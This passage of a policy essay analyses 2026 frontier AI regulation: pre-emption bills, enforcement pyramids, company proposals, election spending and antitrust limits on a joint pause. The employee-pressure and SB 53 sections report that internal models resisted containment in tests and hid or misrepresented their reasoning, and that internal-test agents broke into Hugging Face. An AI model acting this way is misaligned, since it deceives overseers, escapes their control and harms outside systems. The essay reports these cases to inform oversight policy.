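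The bargain also breaks down when an agency depends on one supplier, because it will hesitate to exclude that supplier over a bad audit. And the government can use its power to exclude a company for other purposes, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses showed. Purchasing conditions therefore need to be public and the same for every bidder.

A government has more leverage from controlling access to a whole market than from its own contracts. The European Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their sale, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Few large developers would give up European customers to avoid an audit. But some might release a model elsewhere first and bring it to Europe later, which would leave the rest of the world without that protection.

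### One national rule as the price

The largest incentive on offer to companies in Washington is pre-emption. Companies would accept federal duties and, in return, would no longer have to follow different state laws on the same subject.

The first detailed version came in June 2026, in the draft Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would have barred states from regulating how companies build models. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and, every six months, hire licensed auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems. Fines would have run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation could have cost a company $90 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Both the limit on states and the developers' new duties would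 have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The lawmakers who wrote the draft later split it into 11 bills and put the frontier safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the matters covered by the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws would become federal. According to Broadband Breakfast, states could no longer impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. A summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the lawmakers, lists what the public would get in return, including reports on catastrophic risk from models that developers use only internally.

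The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed some of the revisions but still objected to the pre-emption clause. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This would leave Californians worse off, since their state law already protects them.

OpenAI has proposed yearly audits, protection for whistleblowers, and a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In the earlier example of an agency with a single review team, these terms would prevent a queue, but about 18 of the 30 models submitted each year would be released without a finished review. The evaluation's usefulness would therefore depend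 on how many people Congress funded CAISI to hire.

OpenAI encourages states to copy one another's AI laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that matching laws can create "a de facto national standard" without Congress. He also warns states against "policy creep", meaning adding duties that other states don't impose. States that followed this advice closely would find it hard to correct a weakness they all shared, such as SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

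The bargain changed after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place, require more incident reports, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

Companies would then take on the federal duties while still facing different state rules, so they would have much less reason to support the bill. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the trade group CCIA would accept such a federal minimum. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, said at a debate in December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies want a consistent national approach. Keith reports that Alan Butler, of the privacy group EPIC, suggested at the same event that Congress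 match the strongest state protections. If Congress did that, states would have less reason to add their own rules, and companies would get most of the consistency they ask for. A company that still objected would probably be objecting to how strict the rules are.

The trade could also fail because Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while CAISI would need months or years to license auditors and hire evaluators. A better law would keep each state requirement in force until its federal replacement was working.

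### Persuasion first, penalties later

All these bargains depend on a regulator knowing how to respond when a company falls short. If it punishes every mistake, a willing company may start sending lawyers to every meeting and do only what the law requires. If it never punishes, an unwilling company will take advantage. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that the regulator start with persuasion, move to harsher measures only if persuasion fails, and return to milder ones when the company improves.

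Regulators following this approach learn which companies are sincere from how each one responds, so they don't need to know in advance. They settle most cases with a conversation, because both sides know that harsher measures will follow if it fails. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base and the loss of a licence at the narrow top.

Under the EU Code, a developer has five days to report a serious security breach. The table shows how the AI Office could use its existing powers to respond to a late report if it followed Ayres and Braithwaite. The fines are calculated for a developer with yearly revenue of $65 billion.

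| What the developer does | What the AI Office does |
|---|---|
| Reports on day 12, because nobody knew whose job it was | Calls the company, explains the rule and agrees on a date for naming someone responsible |
| Reports the next breach on day 9, with nobody yet named | Sends a formal request for information, with a deadline and possible fines for misleading answers |
| Sends an answer with important gaps | Evaluates the model itself |
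| Is late a third time | Fines the company 0.1 percent of its revenue, or $65 million |
| Goes on reporting late, or hides a breach | Fines it up to 3 percent, or $1.95 billion, or restricts the model |
| Reports on time for a year | Goes back to phone calls and advice |

Penalties for late reports can backfire, because a company that expects one may decide not to report at all. Reporting late is the cheaper choice only if

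*L* < *q* × *H*,

where *L* is the fine for a late report, *H* is the fine for hiding a breach and *q* is the chance that the authorities discover it. If they discover one hidden breach in ten, the $65 million fine for lateness works only if the fine for hiding is above $650 million. The European maximum leaves room for that. California's doesn't. If the state always imposed its full $1 million for a late report, hiding the incident would cost an average of only $100,000 per violation.

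The approach also penalises a first offence only lightly, which is a bigger weakness in frontier AI than in most industries because one offence could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Starting with persuasion therefore suits a late report or a missing document, but if a company knowingly let a dangerous agent keep running, the regulator should start near its most severe sanctions.

Persuasion doesn't work for long either unless companies expect to be penalized for not complying. In July 2026, a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI replied that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". In a later open letter to EU leaders, groups called for the Commission to follow its information requests, where necessary, with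 evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

Developers have some reason to doubt that it will. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". An American developer might reasonably expect its government to help if the Commission tried to fine it billions.

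### Pressure from employees

A company's own staff can press for safety measures without waiting for a regulator. Mills reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

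Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees. But their views are still worth taking seriously, because they know things about unreleased models that no regulator does and their warnings could lower the value of their own shares. Several said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks are, and employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit before safety.

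Managers who listen to their safety staff keep people they can't easily replace, and hear about problems while they are still easy to fix. In return, they have to give those employees time, computing power and some authority over launches. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That may be partly a response to its staff, though it also faced lawsuits and investigations.

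Staff can easily win a concession that doesn't make the models safe. One idea under discussion at both companies is to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would answer the objection to releasing them, and management might accept it because the models could keep speeding up the company's research. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

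Employees also disagree among themselves, and management can refuse a general plea for caution more easily than one clear request, such as two more weeks of testing. Those who push hardest take a personal risk. OpenAI recently fired the three safety researchers who objected most strongly to the terms it gave its outside assessors.

Outside rules can strengthen these employees' position. A researcher might ask to postpone a launch because nobody has investigated 40 alarms. Without a rule, she is asking a product manager to miss a deadline on her judgement alone. If the law requires the company to investigate alarms, and an auditor will check, the company's lawyers and finance staff have a reason to support her. She also needs somewhere to report the problem if they don't. The EU's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and Congress could add one to the FRONTIER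 Act at almost no cost.

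## Whose interests do company-backed rules serve?

Much of the advice Congress gets on such laws comes from the companies the laws would regulate. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all published plans for outside regulation of their industry. A company may ask for rules because it fears what the industry is building, because it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself, or for both reasons.

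Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes how a company can accept a burden and then get the state to impose it on competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle called the alliances behind such rules "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal sellers for the day. Il Foglio considers Anthropic's Dario Amodei both a bootlegger and a Baptist.

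Anyone can check what a proposal would do, even though outsiders can't check Amodei's motives. He made a similar point when he answered the charge in August, saying that "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026).

### What the companies propose

Anthropic (2026) published its framework in June. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

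OpenAI had published its blueprint on 2 June. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Sam Altman met congressional leaders that same week. OpenAI was offering a complete federal approach while policymakers in Washington were looking for one.

In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be similar to FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the law's terms.

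| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, June | Hassabis, July | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of the most capable models | Anyone whose model passes set benchmark scores | Frontier companies only |
| **Who tests** | An outside evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | CAISI, plus outside auditors and assessors | The standards body, with federal agencies | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
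| **Power to stop a model** | Yes, in one of several forms | No | Yes, once the tests have proved reliable | Yes, including its training and internal use |
| **State laws** | Pre-empted only narrowly, and only by a strong federal law | Pre-empted on frontier safety | Not discussed | Mostly free to go further |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted a body that could limit access to dangerous models. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't support this, since it would let CAISI only recommend changes. Anthropic's plan would let the agency hold back a developer's further models until the developer had completed the required evaluation, while OpenAI's would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its evaluation deadline.

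Anthropic's framework would let an agency block models, but under one option that power is narrow. The agency could use it only if the developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had itself found a significant risk of catastrophe. It couldn't block a model just because its own scientists disagreed with a qualified evaluator that had cleared it. This limit would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked, and that danger is real after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But it would leave the most important judgement to an evaluator that the developer may have hired.

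### Who is exempt, and who bears the cost

Testing and reporting cost about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If they cost $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August rate, but 10 percent for a developer whose annual revenue has just reached $500 million. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt startups, so the burden would be heaviest for medium-sized challengers.

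Amodei replies, in a post reproduced by The Code, that Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He points out that SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million, and Anthropic objected to the lower threshold in California's earlier bill, SB 1047. This is decent evidence against the charge, because a company that wanted to burden small rivals would have welcomed the lower threshold. However, Anthropic was itself much smaller when it objected.

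Exempting small companies also weakens a law's safety protections. Anthropic's rules would not cover a small developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, but Hassabis's would, because they depend only on what a model can do. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. The best solution is probably to cover every dangerous model and pay for small developers' tests from a common fund. Anthropic already suggests using pooled or government money to pay evaluators, though its reason is to keep them independent.

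### Would the rules bind the companies that wrote them?

Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require, such as publishing regular risk reports. Il Foglio sees the same pattern in the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted voluntarily and now wants governments to impose on its competitors. But a rule that burdens Google and OpenAI as much as Anthropic only removes Anthropic's disadvantage from having gone first. The complaint that such rules favor Anthropic is stronger in the case of much smaller rivals.

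Other parts of Anthropic's plans would hurt the company itself. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue. Under the November outline, a developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work. A developer that produced such a model every six months would be unable to use its best model this way for a third to a half of the time. The wait would most hurt companies whose models do the most research, including Anthropic.

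Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He notes that Anthropic has already shown it can give the state one document and follow a different one internally, because it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy.

OpenAI's plan would burden the company that proposed it least. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 anyway, OpenAI already has a testing agreement with CAISI, and the company would still make the final decision on releases. In return, it would no longer face separate state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI would still have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and let certified assessors examine powerful models that it uses only internally.

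Neither June plan would clearly have required OpenAI to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's plan would count any theft of model weights, which is broader than California's rule, but it would count loss of control only if somebody was hurt. OpenAI's reporting duty covers incidents "involving deployed models", and the break-in began in an internal test. Both companies wrote their plans before the break-in, so they weren't trying to avoid this case. But a legislator who copied either text would reproduce the main gap in SB 53.

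### Who would appoint the overseer?

Hassabis expects most of the standards body's money to come from industry, because the body would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants independent members to hold a majority on its board. He doesn't specify who would choose them, which matters more than whether they are called independent. If developers appointed the board, it could be full of distinguished scientists who share the developers' views.

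Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would supervise the body. According to Fortune, only the SEC has explicit legal power to delegate authority to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it. That makes the SEC legally convenient, but it has little reason to employ people who understand pathogens or runaway software, so it would struggle to notice if the tests were too easy.

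Developers would also help design the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests later, so that companies can't train their models to pass them. However, he says passing could become compulsory "quickly" once the testing has proved effective. Congress should probably require the secret tests before it makes passing compulsory. It could also set the industry's contribution by law, because developers would have more influence over the body if they could withhold money after a bad result.

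Anthropic would let developers hire their own evaluators, but it recognises that developers may look for the most lenient one. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, when the stakes are high, assign the best ones at random. This resembles the reform that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest, and it would be better as a requirement.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Companies have already influenced state laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers models based on the computing power used to train them, so that objection can't fully explain the veto. SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047 did.

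The AI Now Institute recounts that Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company said it was not certain. Amodei's June essay gives the company's reasoning, which is that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic preferred laws that made companies disclose what they were doing, and it supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

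One provision SB 53 left out was SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Amendments had already limited this requirement to training and to copies the developer controlled, so the bill Newsom vetoed didn't require anyone to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. A similar requirement in SB 53 could have covered OpenAI's internal agents. Omitting it weakened the law for little benefit, because a company shouldn't run agents it can't stop.

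Compulsory outside evaluation is a harder case. California and New York dropped it in 2025, while Illinois kept it in 2026. CSIS found that strict bills failed and modest ones passed, which one would expect whether lawmakers were yielding to industry or making a necessary compromise. The timing suggests a compromise, since by 2026 Anthropic was supporting the Illinois bill, and both it and OpenAI were asking Congress for outside checks. California's concession secured a law that legislators can strengthen.

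States can build on their AI laws only if Congress lets them. OpenAI calls these laws a foundation for federal legislation and "not its endpoint", but its plan would stop states from adding to them once that legislation passed. A weak federal law with broad pre-emption would make the compromises of 2025 much harder to undo.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and investors can also make it politically risky to propose a strict law. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC, reports that a group called Think Big spent $8.3 million against him. Think Big belongs to Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network was attacking the author of a law that OpenAI, in its June blueprint, wanted Congress to build on.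 Brockman's donations don't necessarily reflect company policy, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill would find them hard to ignore.

An Anthropic-backed group spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and his side had nearly twice as much money as the other, but he lost the Democratic primary 39 percent to 35. The table gives the totals for the two networks. The fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

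| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants** | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| **Known backers** | Greg Brockman, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half the money |
| **Raised before the election** | $125 million | $80 million |
| **Spent on the midterms** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

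Leading the Future has a better record mostly because many of the candidates it chose held safe seats. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the candidates the group supported in close races lost, and that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

These are large sums for a single issue, though Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election. They are small for the donors. Anthropic's half of Public First's $80 million is less than six hours of its revenue.

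Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, a bill Anthropic had once opposed. That suggests Anthropic doesn't want only rules that suit it. But both networks get most of their money from people who expect to profit from AI, and neither represents the voters who want it to stop. In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters said companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32 percent said they should continue. No company plan includes such a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the closest proposal in Congress, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI.

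### Permission to slow down together

The most disputed request is for permission to slow down jointly. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He said some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as asking for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

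Companies don't need an antitrust exemption just to warn one another about dangers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyberthreats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that statement a useful model for sharing flaws in AI models and reports of incidents. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that he saw no need for a waiver to talk.

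Agreeing to hold back models is different. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. The classic example is an agreement to limit output, and Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks very much like one.

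Even if a court does weigh both sides, it may not accept safety as a defence. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't their customers. But a company that lost would owe three times the damage, so if customers proved that a pause had cost them $2 billion, it would owe $6 billion.

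The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on that model and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, but the companies have little reason to trust each other. If they sign a contract with inspections and penalties, the pause is more likely to hold, but the contract gives a prosecutor the evidence they would need. A middle version, in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend but still risky.

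Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. His point is economically sound, because a cartel usually breaks down when a newcomer sells what its members are holding back, and regulation that keeps newcomers out would protect the cartel. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere has its own interests, since it competes with that group and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts in Congress.

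Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argues that existing laws cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says genuine safety work needs no antitrust exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Khan and Kanter are right about sharing information, but their argument doesn't settle whether rivals may agree to slow down. Without such an agreement or a common rule, companies remain in a race that makes each of them less careful.

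Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the frontier AI race, so a slowdown could preserve its lead. The effect depends on who has to slow down. Amodei says he wants to restrain only the very best models and leave those catching up alone. If a leader six months ahead lost three months this way, its lead would fall to three months, whereas slowing everyone equally would keep it at six. A proposal that also restrained the followers would therefore deserve much more suspicion.

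Profits can't show whether an agreement improves safety. In the earlier payoff table, both companies earn more when both are careful, but members of a cartel also earn more when they all refrain from competing. Someone who doesn't share in the profits has to judge whether the public gains.

The Justice Department could do some of this under present law. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern. The department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance, but its approval wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross set thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. A law would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario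 Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulating every US frontier company the most effective way to slow down.

There is therefore a case for a waiver only as a stopgap until Congress acts. It should apply only to the most capable models, expire on a fixed date and exclude any discussion of prices or customers. Government officials should attend the talks and publish any agreement the companies reach. Companies worried about safety could accept those terms, which would offer little to a cartel.
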